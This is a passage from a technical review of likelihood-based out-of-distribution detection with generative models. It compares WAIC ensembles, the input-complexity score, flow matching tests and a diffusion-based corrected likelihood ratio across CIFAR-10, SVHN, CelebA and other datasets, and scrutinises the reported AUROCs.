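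| Image | Mean, nats | Variance, nats² | WAIC score from nats | WAIC score from bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −7,100 | 400 | −7,500 | −3.3344 |
| SVHN | −4,600 | 3,600 | −8,200 | −2.1611 |

WAIC ranks the house number as more foreign when likelihood is measured in nats, but as more familiar when it is measured in bits per dimension. In bits per dimension, the variance changes only the third or fourth decimal place of the score, so the score is nearly the same as raw likelihood and gives the same reversed rankings reported in 2018.

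The next table gives the disagreement needed to flag the SVHN image in each unit, always expressed in nats per image for comparison.

| Unit of the log-likelihood | Standard deviation needed (nats) |
|---|---|
| Bits per image | 46 |
| Nats per image | 54 |
| Bits per dimension | 2,307 |
| Nats per dimension | 2,771 |

The choice between bits and nats can change whether WAIC flags an image. If an image's likelihood scores had a standard deviation of 50 across the networks, WAIC would flag it in one unit and miss it in the other. With either unit measured per dimension, the networks' scores would have to differ by half the image's total code length for WAIC to flag the image.

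A consistent change of units multiplies both terms of the input-complexity score by the same constant, so units cause a problem only when they are mixed. In the WAIC score, even a consistent change effectively alters the weight on the variance, which is 1 in nats and different in other units. Nats are the right choice for the original criterion because the expansion that produces the variance uses natural logarithms. That derivation does not apply to a new image from an unknown source, so the theory gives no reason to prefer nats for OOD detection.

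Image size has a similar effect. Doubling an image's width and height gives it four times as many values. If the gap between the two means stays constant per dimension, it becomes four times as large in nats. If each network's likelihoods are consistently too high or too low across the whole image, the standard deviation also grows fourfold, and the variance sixteenfold. The same disagreement per dimension can therefore be too small to flag a 32×32 image but large enough to flag a 64×64 one, so a good result at one size may not hold at another. If the networks' differences were independent from pixel to pixel, the variance would grow only fourfold, and the balance between the variance and the gap would not change.

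### A toy case where WAIC should fail

Choi and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect WAIC to fail. They tested whether it would recognise the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian as abnormal by drawing samples from one and fitting an ensemble of ten Gaussians to them, leaving out a data point each time. For every number of dimensions they tried, the WAIC score was highest at the centre and fell steadily with distance, just as the likelihood does. WAIC would therefore rate a point at the centre as the least abnormal, even though it lies far inside the shell that forms the typical set.

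The normal example from Gelman and colleagues explains why. Across d-dimensional Gaussians that differ only in their fitted mean, the log-likelihood of a point at distance r from the centre has variance r²/n + d/(2n²). This variance is smallest at the centre, where the mean log-likelihood is largest, so both terms of the score favour the centre.

Choi and colleagues believed, based on their measurements, that Glow maps images of house numbers (SVHN) to latent vectors inside the shell of the CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that "WAIC should fail to distinguish SVHN as OoD."

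The argument depends on how the members of the ensemble differ. If they agree on the mean but differ in their width σ, the log-density at the centre is a constant minus d·log σ, which changes a great deal with σ. In the shell, the log-density barely changes, because a wider Gaussian loses density from being spread out but gains about as much from falling off more slowly. The members therefore disagree more about the log-density at the centre than in the shell. In 3,072 dimensions, once the widths differ by a standard deviation of more than about 1.3 per cent, the variance at the centre exceeds the centre's advantage of 1,536 nats, and WAIC would correctly reject the centre.

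Gaussians fitted to almost the same data do not differ that much. Even if each fit used a fresh sample of n points, the widths would vary by a fraction of about 1/√(2nd), which is below the required 1/√(2d) whenever n is more than 1. Neural networks that start from different random weights have no such limit. So the toy case shows that WAIC fails when ensemble members are close to one another, but not what happens when they are further apart.

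### The published results

Choi and colleagues trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10, each for 200,000 steps on a single graphics card, and five VAEs on each of MNIST and FashionMNIST. For the VAEs, they estimated the log-likelihood by averaging over 16 sampled codes per image, which gives a tighter lower bound than the usual one.

They also computed a simpler score from the hidden representation. For Glow, it is the distance from an image's latent vector to the shell of radius √3,072, so it directly tests typicality. For the VAEs, it is the "rate", the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes for the image and the model's prior distribution over codes. The table gives AUROCs.

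| Trained on → tested on | Raw likelihood | WAIC score | Latent distance or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.744 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 | 0.229 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet at 32×32 | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 mirrored left to right | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.462 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.506 | 0.504 | 0.440 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 | 0.871 |
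| FashionMNIST → Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 | 0.832 |
| FashionMNIST → NotMNIST (typeset letters) | 0.920 | 0.987 | 0.928 |
| FashionMNIST → FashionMNIST upside down | 0.668 | 0.740 | 0.586 |

The SVHN result is striking because five networks together separate the two datasets perfectly, without outliers in training or a compressor, even though a single network ranks them almost exactly the wrong way round. On CelebA, WAIC also does far better than any score Serrà and colleagues got from compressed sizes. But neither result comes with a measure of how much it varies between sets of five networks, and other researchers later failed to reproduce them.

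The flipped photographs are a useful control. A mirrored CIFAR-10 image is still an ordinary photograph of an animal or vehicle, so 0.500 is the appropriate score. An upside-down one is not ordinary, and a person would often notice, but WAIC misses it completely (0.504). The five networks evidently agree as well on upside-down images as on upright ones. Flipping an image leaves its complexity and the differences between neighbouring pixels unchanged. If likelihood depends mainly on such local features, as Kirichenko and colleagues and Schirrmeister and colleagues argue, then flipping should not make the networks' likelihoods diverge, because an ensemble can only reveal uncertainty about properties that affect its members' outputs.

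The gains on FashionMNIST are smaller. On MNIST and Omniglot, the simple out-of-distribution images in this test, the rate of a VAE does better than WAIC without using the likelihood. A classifier trained on the clothing labels does better still, at 0.941 and 0.943.

Choi and colleagues traced the weakness to the VAE's likelihood, which depends mostly on the error in reconstructing pixels. Their clothing model turned digits into barely recognisable shapes, but the total pixel error was about the same as for clothes, because a digit covers little of the image. They retrained the ensemble with the weight on the rate reduced to a tenth, which puts more emphasis on accurate reconstruction, and reported that this fixed the detector. They made this change after seeing the method fail on particular outliers, so it uses information that isn't supposed to be available in this task.

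WAIC's clearest success may be on adversarial inputs. The group altered images in the direction that most raised their likelihood under a VAE. Raw likelihood then failed to detect them, with AUROCs of 0 and 0.001 for the MNIST and FashionMNIST models, while WAIC scored 1.000 on both. An input tuned to one network's weights presumably does not get a high likelihood from the other four, so the networks disagree strongly. This error is peculiar to one trained network, as WAIC assumes, whereas all the networks share the complexity bias.

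The group also tested WAIC on credit-card fraud, training on normal transactions and testing on 492 normal and 492 fraudulent ones. A single VAE reached an AUROC of 0.946, and WAIC reached 0.947. At the threshold that catches 95 per cent of frauds, the false-alarm rate fell from 15.7 to 15.2 per cent, a difference of two or three transactions. A classifier trained on examples of fraud scored 0.991. Raw likelihood already ranks fraud correctly here, so WAIC had no reversed ranking to correct, and training extra networks barely improved the results.

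As a further test of disagreement, the group trained ensembles of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. These networks give no likelihood to average, so the group used the variance of the discriminators' outputs as the OOD score. On CIFAR-10→SVHN, a single discriminator scored 0.683 and the ensemble variance only 0.623, so disagreement alone did not detect the house numbers. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, the variance appears to do better than a single discriminator, scoring 0.871 against 0.451. However, all eight printed values for the variance on FashionMNIST are identical to those for the VAE's rate in the main results. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree to the third decimal eight times, so one of the columns was probably copied by mistake.

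### The latent-radius explanation

Choi and colleagues argued that WAIC should not detect SVHN, then looked for a reason why it did. They measured how far from the centre their Glow models placed the latent vectors of each dataset. Images from CIFAR-10 should lie at about 55.4, but the mean distances for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all fell between 42 and 54. (Osada and colleagues, with their own models, found both CIFAR-10 and SVHN at about the expected distance.) The distances varied more from network to network for SVHN and CelebA than for CIFAR-10, and Choi and colleagues think this variation allows WAIC to flag the two foreign datasets.

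At a distance of 50 from the origin, moving a latent vector outwards or inwards by one unit changes the Gaussian part of the log-likelihood by about 50 nats. The networks could therefore produce the standard deviation of 54 nats required for the invented house number by placing it at distances that differ by a little over one unit, or about 2 per cent, which is plausible.

However, distance is only one part of a flow's likelihood. If a network shrinks all its latent vectors by 2 per cent, the Gaussian term of an image at distance 50 rises by 49.5 nats, but the log-determinant falls by 62.1 nats, for a net fall of under 13. Two networks can therefore place an image at different distances and still give it nearly equal likelihoods. Confirming the explanation would require evidence that the total log-likelihoods of house numbers vary by the required amount. The published AUROCs don't provide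 it, because they combine the mean and the variance in a single score.

Choi and colleagues hypothesize that SVHN differs so much from CIFAR-10 that its likelihoods depend heavily on a network's starting weights and architectural settings, though their five networks differed only in starting weights. They call WAIC's success a puzzle. They also consider it premature to blame the reversals of 2018 on the typical set alone, because a more robust estimate of likelihood seemed to remove them.

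## Do the reported gains hold up in later experiments?

Later experiments have not reproduced WAIC's perfect score on SVHN, the most striking result from either correction. The input-complexity score has held up better on CIFAR-10→SVHN, where its original AUROC with PNG as the compressor recurs almost exactly on a newer kind of model. But in the same experiments, for models trained on faces, subtracting the compressed size makes detection much worse than using the likelihood alone.

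### WAIC on other Glow models

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues tested WAIC as a possible baseline for their typicality test. They trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10 and tried to reproduce a histogram from Choi and colleagues, in which SVHN scores were lower and more spread out than CIFAR-10 scores. In the new histogram, the SVHN scores overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or were higher, so WAIC could not identify the SVHN images as out-of-distribution.

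Nalisnick and colleagues identified two differences between their training and that of Choi and colleagues, who used the Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp (an optimiser is the rule that adjusts a network's weights after each batch) and stopped training early based on held-out images. Neither difference affected the result, so Nalisnick and colleagues left WAIC out of their comparison and published no AUROC for it.

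Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) next tested WAIC in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, as a baseline for their own method. Their method computes several statistics of an image under the model and flags images whose values are rare in the training data. The team included Alexander Alemi, one of the three researchers who proposed WAIC. They trained five networks on each of five datasets, using VAEs for greyscale images and Glow for colour, and applied every method to the same networks. The table shows some of their AUROCs.

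| Trained on → tested on | Model | Raw likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | Glow | 0.064 | 0.143 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | Glow | 0.914 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10 → ImageNet at 32×32 | Glow | 0.794 | 0.870 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.990 | 0.802 |
| SVHN → CelebA | Glow | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| CelebA → SVHN | Glow | 0.008 | 0.139 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.404 | 0.507 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | VAE | 0.931 | 0.950 |
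| FashionMNIST → Omniglot | VAE | 0.995 | 0.893 |
| FashionMNIST → random noise | VAE | 0.998 | 0.878 |

On CIFAR-10→SVHN, WAIC raises the AUROC from 0.064 for the raw likelihood to 0.143, whereas the original WAIC paper reported 1.000. The later paper's text gives WAIC's AUROC as 0.06, which is probably a slip because it matches the raw likelihood's figure in the table. Both values are far below chance. The group's own method scored 0.973 on this pair.

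Compared with raw likelihood, WAIC raises the AUROC on 13 of the 36 pairs in the full results, lowers it on 14 and leaves it unchanged on nine. Seven of the drops exceed 0.1, and five of those are on pairs that raw likelihood separated almost perfectly. On SVHN→CIFAR-10, for example, the AUROC falls from 0.990 to 0.802. The variance term can reverse a correct ranking only when the five networks' scores vary more for the SVHN image than for the CIFAR-10 image. The fall therefore implies that this happened in roughly a fifth of comparisons or more, even though all five networks were trained on SVHN. Morningstar and colleagues ranked the methods on every pair, and WAIC's average rank was 3.06, worse than raw likelihood's 2.2.

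WAIC had little room to improve on FashionMNIST→MNIST here, because the raw likelihood of these VAEs already scored 0.931, compared with 0.423 in the original paper. Morningstar and colleagues used a hidden code of only two numbers. When they tried longer codes, the likelihoods were higher, but the competing methods did substantially worse.

### Both corrections on one Glow

Neither of these experiments included the input-complexity score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) tested both corrections on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet at 64×64 pixels. Each test used 1,024 images from each source, and the input-complexity score used PNG as its compressor.

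They also tested adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs with small changes chosen to make a classifier mislabel them. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), can change each pixel value by up to 2/256 or 8/256 of the brightness range. The other, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for the smallest total change that fools the classifier. The table gives the AUROCs.

| OOD images | S, CIFAR-10 model | WAIC, CIFAR-10 model | S, TinyImageNet model | WAIC, TinyImageNet model |
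|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.398 | 0.119 |
| Bedrooms | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.480 | 0.635 |
| Living rooms | 0.878 | 0.848 | 0.616 | 0.678 |
| PGD, up to 2/256 | 0.607 | 0.418 | 0.560 | 0.405 |
| PGD, up to 8/256 | 0.988 | 0.732 | 0.950 | 0.498 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.513 | 0.479 | 0.505 | 0.484 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

WAIC's AUROC on CIFAR-10→CelebA was 0.997 in the original paper but 0.504 in Osada and colleagues' experiments. Its success on adversarial inputs doesn't carry over either. Choi and colleagues altered images to raise their likelihood under a VAE, and a change tuned to one generative model can easily make likelihoods differ across an ensemble of them. Osada and colleagues attacked a classifier instead, so there was no particular reason to expect the flows' likelihoods to differ on the altered images.

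S detects the stronger PGD attack almost perfectly, probably because the attack adds fine-grained noise, which increases the model's code length more than the PNG file size. Neither correction detects the Carlini–Wagner images, although the classifier mislabeled all of them.

Three features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. It has no SVHN test and no column for raw likelihood, so we can't tell whether either correction improved on the uncorrected model. The WAIC ensemble also combined five different networks, four that limited their scale factors in different ways and a fifth trained on images with added noise. And the printed formula for S divides the compressed size, but not the log-likelihood, by the number of dimensions. If the software followed the formula, it changed log-likelihoods in the thousands by only a few units, and the S columns are almost the same as raw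 likelihood.

(The paper also gives S an AUROC of 0.050 on photographs of towers, with the CIFAR-10 model. A second measure in the same paper, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 0.588 for that test. With two groups of equal size, an AUROC of 0.050 would cap the second measure at about 0.36, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

### Flow matching models

Bomatter and colleagues ran the most complete comparison in 2026. They trained flow matching models on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and tested each model on the other two datasets. They took all in-distribution images from test sets, avoiding the advantage Serrà and colleagues gave Glow by scoring its training images. They used PNG to compute S, with both terms in bits per dimension, and trained five networks from different starting weights for WAIC.

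The table adds their results for the two-sided likelihood test of Nalisnick and colleagues and for their own method, which examines the latent vector.

| Trained on → tested on | Raw likelihood | S with PNG | WAIC | Two-sided test | Latent-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
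| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend at most 0.008 on either side of these figures. They come from resampling the test images, so they don't reflect any variation from retraining the networks.

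The first row is good evidence that the original S result with PNG was sound. Serrà and colleagues reported 0.787 for PNG on this pair with both Glow and PixelCNN++, and flow matching gives 0.782. Their main figure of 0.950 came from FLIF, which Bomatter and colleagues did not try. The results agree less closely on CelebA, where flow matching gives 0.615 and the earlier figures were 0.794 and 0.756. The two-sided test, which needs no compressor, does as well as S on SVHN and better on every other pair except CIFAR-10→CelebA.

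Later experiments include models trained on SVHN, a test missing from the original paper. Raw likelihood separates CIFAR-10 and CelebA from SVHN almost perfectly, but S lowers the AUROC to 0.729 on CIFAR-10 and 0.884 on CelebA. This drop is expected because S removes the entropy term, which had helped raw likelihood here.

Neither correction improves on raw likelihood over the six pairs, where raw likelihood averages 0.58 and each correction averages 0.55. These averages depend on which datasets the researchers chose, but the six pairs are all the possible pairings of three standard datasets.

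### Testing the latent noise

Signal in the Noise, the method Bomatter and colleagues propose, replaces the likelihood with a statistical test of whether the values in an image's latent vector resemble independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each vector has 3,072 values, which is enough to test a single image.

The method uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to measure how far the distribution of the vector's values departs from a normal distribution. It also breaks the vector into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean power. This ratio is 1 for independent noise and higher when the vector contains repeating patterns. Bomatter and colleagues convert each result to its percentile among held-out in-distribution images and use the higher percentile as the OOD score.

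This beats both corrections on all six pairs and loses to raw likelihood only on SVHN→CelebA, by 0.003. However, it also has trouble with plain images. Large patches of constant background remain visible in the latent vector, even for CIFAR-10 images, so the first check flags some familiar images. It also misses many faces on CIFAR-10→CelebA, where its AUROC is 0.671.

### How much does the training set matter?

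Swapping the training source and the foreign source shows how far a score depends on the model's training. If a score measured only some fixed property of each image, regardless of the training set, the swap would reverse every ranking, and the AUROCs for the two directions would add up to exactly 1. Random guessing also gives a sum of 1, and perfect detection in both directions gives 2. The table shows these sums, calculated from the figures of Bomatter and colleagues.

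| Datasets | Raw likelihood | S with PNG | WAIC | Two-sided test | Latent-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 1.085 | 1.511 | 1.077 | 1.744 | 1.932 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 1.224 | 0.839 | 1.059 | 1.109 | 1.581 |
| SVHN and CelebA | 1.178 | 0.961 | 1.185 | 1.651 | 1.982 |

For raw likelihood, all three sums are close to 1. So the near-perfect AUROC on SVHN→CIFAR-10 and the very poor one on CIFAR-10→SVHN largely have the same cause, which is that house numbers take fewer bits than photographs under either model. This agrees with Schirrmeister and colleagues, who found that Glow models trained on different datasets rank images almost identically.

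S is a real improvement for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but its sum falls below 1 for both pairs of datasets that include CelebA. For those pairs, the correction removes the little information the likelihood contained about the training source and replaces the complexity bias with a different fixed bias.

WAIC barely changes the sums. It improves the CIFAR-10→SVHN result from 0.105 to 0.332, but a worse result on SVHN→CIFAR-10 offsets this gain.

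### Why S fails on models trained on faces

S is the model's code length minus PNG's, so it ranks a pair of images correctly only when the model saves more bits over PNG on the in-distribution image. The AUROC of 0.224 therefore means that the model trained on CelebA faces saved more bits on the CIFAR-10 photograph than on the face in 78 per cent of pairs. When house numbers replace the CIFAR-10 photographs, the share is 92 per cent.

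Bomatter and colleagues report these failures but don't explain them, so the reasons given here are an interpretation. The savings seem to depend more on which dataset is tested than on which one the model was trained on. A model trained on CelebA's faces usually saves more on CIFAR-10 photographs than on faces, as does a model trained on CIFAR-10. The CelebA model also saves more on SVHN's house numbers than on faces, as does a model trained on SVHN.

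One likely cause is that a model can save fewer bits relative to PNG on faces than on CIFAR-10 photographs. Serrà and colleagues found that faces tended to compress better, and a model can't save more bits than the compressed file contains. Much of what a network uses to predict the pixels of a busy photograph, such as the link between colour channels, is common to nearly all photographs, so a model trained only on faces can use it too.

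This doesn't explain the house numbers, which PNG compresses even better. Perhaps their three colour channels are unusually similar. The model can use this similarity but PNG can't, as with the invented black-and-white portrait that S misranked.

Subtracting the compressed size lowers the AUROC on CelebA→SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077. House numbers have small files, so less is subtracted from their code length, which should raise the AUROC. But the subtraction also removes much of the variation within each dataset. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, halving the average gap between the datasets and cutting the spread within each to about a third would lower the AUROC by this amount. The two sets of scores would be closer together on average but overlap less, and they would still be in the wrong order.

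S failed here with PNG as its compressor. Another compressor might avoid the failure, as FLIF avoided JPEG2000's failure on MNIST in the original tests, but a developer with no sample outliers would not know to switch compressors.

### Disagreement among flow matching networks

To find out why WAIC did so badly, Bomatter and colleagues plotted the mean and variance of the log-likelihoods across their five CIFAR-10 networks. WAIC relies on the variance being higher for out-of-distribution images, but the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped heavily, so they were little help in telling the two apart.

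Subtracting a quantity unrelated to the source adds noise to the score, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. The AUROC moves in this direction in five of the six pairs. For example, it rises from 0.179 to 0.449 on CelebA→SVHN, where the ranking was reversed, and falls from 0.999 to 0.736 on SVHN→CelebA, where the ranking was good. On the sixth pair, CIFAR-10→CelebA, it was already at chance and falls slightly below it.

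Bomatter and colleagues suggest that flow matching models give much more stable likelihoods than the Glow models of the original paper, and cite other recent work on this stability. This can only be part of the explanation. If the five networks had agreed almost exactly, the variance would have been negligible and WAIC would have scored about the same as raw likelihood, which scored 0.105 on CIFAR-10→SVHN. WAIC scored 0.332, so the variance must have changed the order of at least a fifth of the pairs. The networks disagreed enough to affect the score, but their disagreement didn't distinguish house numbers from photographs.

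The two observations are compatible. Networks whose code lengths for an image agree to within 1 or 2 per cent are stable by most standards, but they can still differ enough to change the image's WAIC ranking.

Some of the disagreement may come from numerical error. Computing an exact flow matching likelihood requires measuring how much the flow expands space along the image's path, which in 3,072 dimensions takes thousands of derivative calculations at every solver step. A common shortcut estimates the expansion from random directions, which adds random error to the likelihood of every image, in-distribution or not. Bomatter and colleagues needed about six minutes per 1,000 images, or 0.36 seconds each, which seems too fast for the exact calculation. If they used the shortcut, part of the variance would come from the random directions rather than from differences between the networks.

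The ensemble also needed much more computing time. One network took about 20 hours to train, and the four extra networks per dataset added around 400 hours to the roughly 100 that the main comparison had required.

### Why do the WAIC results conflict?

Stable flow matching cannot explain the two earlier failures, which used Glow. The groups all get similarly poor results from raw likelihood, which scores 0.075 on CIFAR-10→SVHN in the original paper, 0.064 for Morningstar and colleagues and 0.105 for Bomatter and colleagues. The conflict must therefore come from the variance, and there are several possible reasons for it.

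The published AUROCs make it unlikely that a units error explains WAIC's failures on SVHN. WAIC computed from log-likelihoods per dimension is almost identical to raw likelihood, so it would fail there too. But WAIC differs clearly from raw likelihood in the original paper, in the results of Morningstar and colleagues (0.802 against 0.990 on SVHN→CIFAR-10) and in those of Bomatter and colleagues, so the variance noticeably affected the score in all three. Bomatter and colleagues also describe converting to bits per dimension specifically for the complexity score. Confusing nats with bits per image would change the weight on the variance by a factor of only 1.44, which is probably too little to turn 0.143 into 1.000. The 2019 attempt has no AUROC, so it can't be checked this way.

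SVHN and CIFAR-10 images are both 32×32, so resizing cannot explain the conflict on that pair. It may well matter for CelebA, because every group has to shrink its photographs. Results for raw likelihood on CIFAR-10→CelebA range from 0.496 for Bomatter and colleagues to 0.914 for Morningstar and colleagues, with the two earlier papers in between.

A result from Morningstar and colleagues suggests that image processing left traces in the CelebA images. Their Glow models trained on CelebA should assign a mirrored face about the same likelihood as the original. Yet mirrored faces score 0.600 under raw likelihood, 0.754 under WAIC and up to 0.985 under the group's own method, whereas mirrored CIFAR-10 images stay within 0.01 of 0.5 under all of them. Something other than the subject of the image seems to distinguish the mirrored faces, and it could affect other CelebA results too.

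The two failures with Glow are not fully independent. Morningstar and colleagues copied the design of Nalisnick and colleagues, with three blocks of eight steps and 400 hidden units, and the two groups share an author, Balaji Lakshminarayanan. Both groups also set the last layer of each small network in the flow to zero at the start of training. According to Morningstar and colleagues, this means the whole flow initially only rearranges pixels. The members of an ensemble of these flows therefore all start as the same function, even though their hidden weights differ, and they may remain more similar as a result.

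The original networks were unusual in at least one respect, because they placed CIFAR-10 images closer to the centre of the latent space than a well-fitted flow should. But using different designs does not guarantee that networks will disagree usefully. When Osada and colleagues combined five deliberately different networks, WAIC still did no better than chance on CelebA.

The choice of optimiser and the use of early stopping made no difference to WAIC's performance in the 2019 experiments. Morningstar and colleagues used a third optimiser, Adamax, with a learning rate up to 100 times higher, and WAIC failed again. They also penalised large weights, because they found that Glow otherwise memorised its training images to an extreme degree. This penalty might have contributed to the failure, since networks that memorise might disagree more about out-of-distribution images. But it would not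 explain the 2019 failure, because the published training details for that work include no such penalty.

A single badly trained network could have produced the original result. For an AUROC near 1, almost every house number must score below even the busiest CIFAR-10 photographs. If a photograph needs 5 bits per dimension, or about 10,650 nats, and has a variance of 400, a house number that needs 4,600 nats scores lower only if its variance exceeds about 6,450. If four of the five networks agree exactly on the house number and the fifth differs by D nats, the variance is 0.16 D², so a difference of about 200 nats is enough. That is less than 0.1 bits per dimension, too small for anyone to notice a fault from average likelihoods. But the fifth network would have to agree closely with the others on CIFAR-10 images, or the variance would rise there too.

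None of these papers reports how much WAIC's AUROC varies between ensembles of five networks. The original 1.000 could therefore be accurate for the ensemble tested but, by chance, higher than most other ensembles would get.

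## Do the corrections carry over to diffusion models and other kinds of data?

A diffusion model's likelihood combines contributions from different noise levels, and most of the complexity bias lies in those with the least noise. Part of the likelihood can therefore replace the compressor as the estimate of complexity. This is useful for data such as brain recordings and molecular structures, which show the same bias but have no standard file format comparable to PNG.

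### How a diffusion model's likelihood splits

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In each training step, the software picks one of T noise levels and mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the lowest noise level to almost 0 at the highest. A network predicts ε from x_t and the noise level t. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time.

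Like a VAE, a diffusion model is trained with a bound on the log-likelihood instead of the exact value. Apart from terms that barely depend on the image, the bound is a weighted sum of the network's squared errors in predicting the noise ε, one for each noise level, so small errors mean a high likelihood.

At low noise levels, the network must separate faint noise from the image's fine detail. This is harder in grass than in a clear sky, where any speckle must be noise. Suppose the detail and the added noise are both Gaussian, with standard deviations s and σ, and the detail varies independently from pixel to pixel. Even a perfect network then has a mean squared error of s²/(s² + σ²) per pixel. With σ = 0.1, the error is 0.50 for a textured image (s = 0.1) and 0.01 for a nearly flat one (s = 0.01), an advantage of 0.49 for the flatter image. With σ = 1, the errors are about 0.01 and 0.0001,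 so the advantage almost disappears. Only the coarse layout survives that much noise, and the network can use it only if it has learned what such images look like.

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, plotted the average error at each noise level. A model trained on FashionMNIST made smaller errors on MNIST digits than on clothes at low noise levels, but larger ones at higher levels. Models trained on MNIST or SVHN made larger errors on the more complex images from other datasets, as Bishop's rule requires.

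### The Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio

Goodier and Campbell use the low-noise errors as the reference that S takes from a compressor. Their Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio (CCLR) works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image at 100 levels spread evenly over the range, and record the network's absolute error at each.
2. Multiply each error by 0.5 + t/T, which gives the highest noise levels three times the weight of the lowest.
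3. Average the weighted errors over all levels to get L(all).
4. Average them over the levels below a threshold k to get L(low), repeating the measurements T/k times so that this average rests on as many samples.
5. Compute CCLR = L(low) − L(all).

A lower CCLR means the image is more likely to be OOD. To see why, let A be the average weighted error below the threshold and B the average above it. Since L(all) = (k/T)·A + (1 − k/T)·B,

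CCLR = (1 − k/T) · (A − B)

An image therefore looks foreign when its high-noise error is large compared with its low-noise error. B plays the part of the model's code length in S, and A plays the part of the compressed size. (The published algorithm pools the repeated low-noise measurements with a log-sum-exp instead of a plain average, so the identity is only approximate in practice.)

The name "likelihood ratio" is also approximate. Absolute errors and hand-picked weights no longer give a bound on the log-likelihood, so CCLR isn't a difference between two code lengths, and zero has no special meaning as a threshold.

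The main experiment used models with T = 1,000 and evaluated them on 1,000 random test images from each source. The table gives AUROCs, and "total loss" means L(all) alone.

| OOD score | FashionMNIST → MNIST | CIFAR-10 → SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 0.784 | 0.941 |
| CCLR, k = T/2 | 0.985 | 0.964 |
| CCLR, k = T/3 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| CCLR, k = T/5 | 1.000 | 0.955 |
| CCLR, k = T/10 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
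| CCLR, k = T/20 | 1.000 | 0.947 |

The threshold hardly matters, which is fortunate, because a developer without outliers could not tune it.

The AUROC of 0.941 for uncorrected loss on SVHN is suspicious. Goodier and Campbell call it surprisingly good, but their own error curves show larger errors on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at every noise level, so the total loss should also be larger on CIFAR-10 and the AUROC should be below 0.5. If this one score has the wrong sign, the true value would be 0.059, close to the 0.064 to 0.105 that other groups found for raw likelihood. In that case, provided the corrected score has the right sign, the correction would have fixed a severe reversal instead of adding 0.023 to a good result.

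CCLR needs no compressor and does slightly better on these two pairs than S with Glow and FLIF, which Goodier and Campbell list at 0.998 and 0.950. Some diffusion detectors measure how well the model rebuilds a damaged image instead of using likelihood. The best of these reaches 0.992 on CIFAR-10→SVHN in the same comparison. Goodier and Campbell give no AUROC for SVHN→CIFAR-10 or MNIST→FashionMNIST, so it is unclear whether CCLR, like S, worsens rankings that raw likelihood gets right.

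### Later work on diffusion likelihoods

Some researchers still use the uncorrected bound. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) describes detecting SVHN, all-zero images and uniform noise by estimating the bound from 20 randomly sampled terms. Using more terms improved detection, but 20 were enough, whereas CCLR as published needs 300 noise predictions per image with k = T/2 and 2,100 with k = T/20.

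Uncorrected likelihood can also help predict a scientific model's errors. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025), a diffusion model estimates the joint likelihood of an input and another model's prediction for it. After 500 epochs of training, this likelihood correlated clearly with the size of the prediction error. Earlier checkpoints were less informative, and the median log-likelihood stayed near zero for the first 150 epochs. Longer training helped here, but no stopping point removed the reversal in the 2018 experiments with Glow.

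Others look at the path an image takes as it becomes noise. In 2024, Heng, Thiery and Soh, who also ran the resizing experiment with CelebA, used the path's rate of change and curvature. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method resisted the complexity bias on images, and extends the method to molecules. Few scores resist this bias. Using flow matching, Bomatter and colleagues found that every score they plotted except their latent-noise test depended strongly on PNG size, even among CIFAR-10's own test images.

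### Brain recordings

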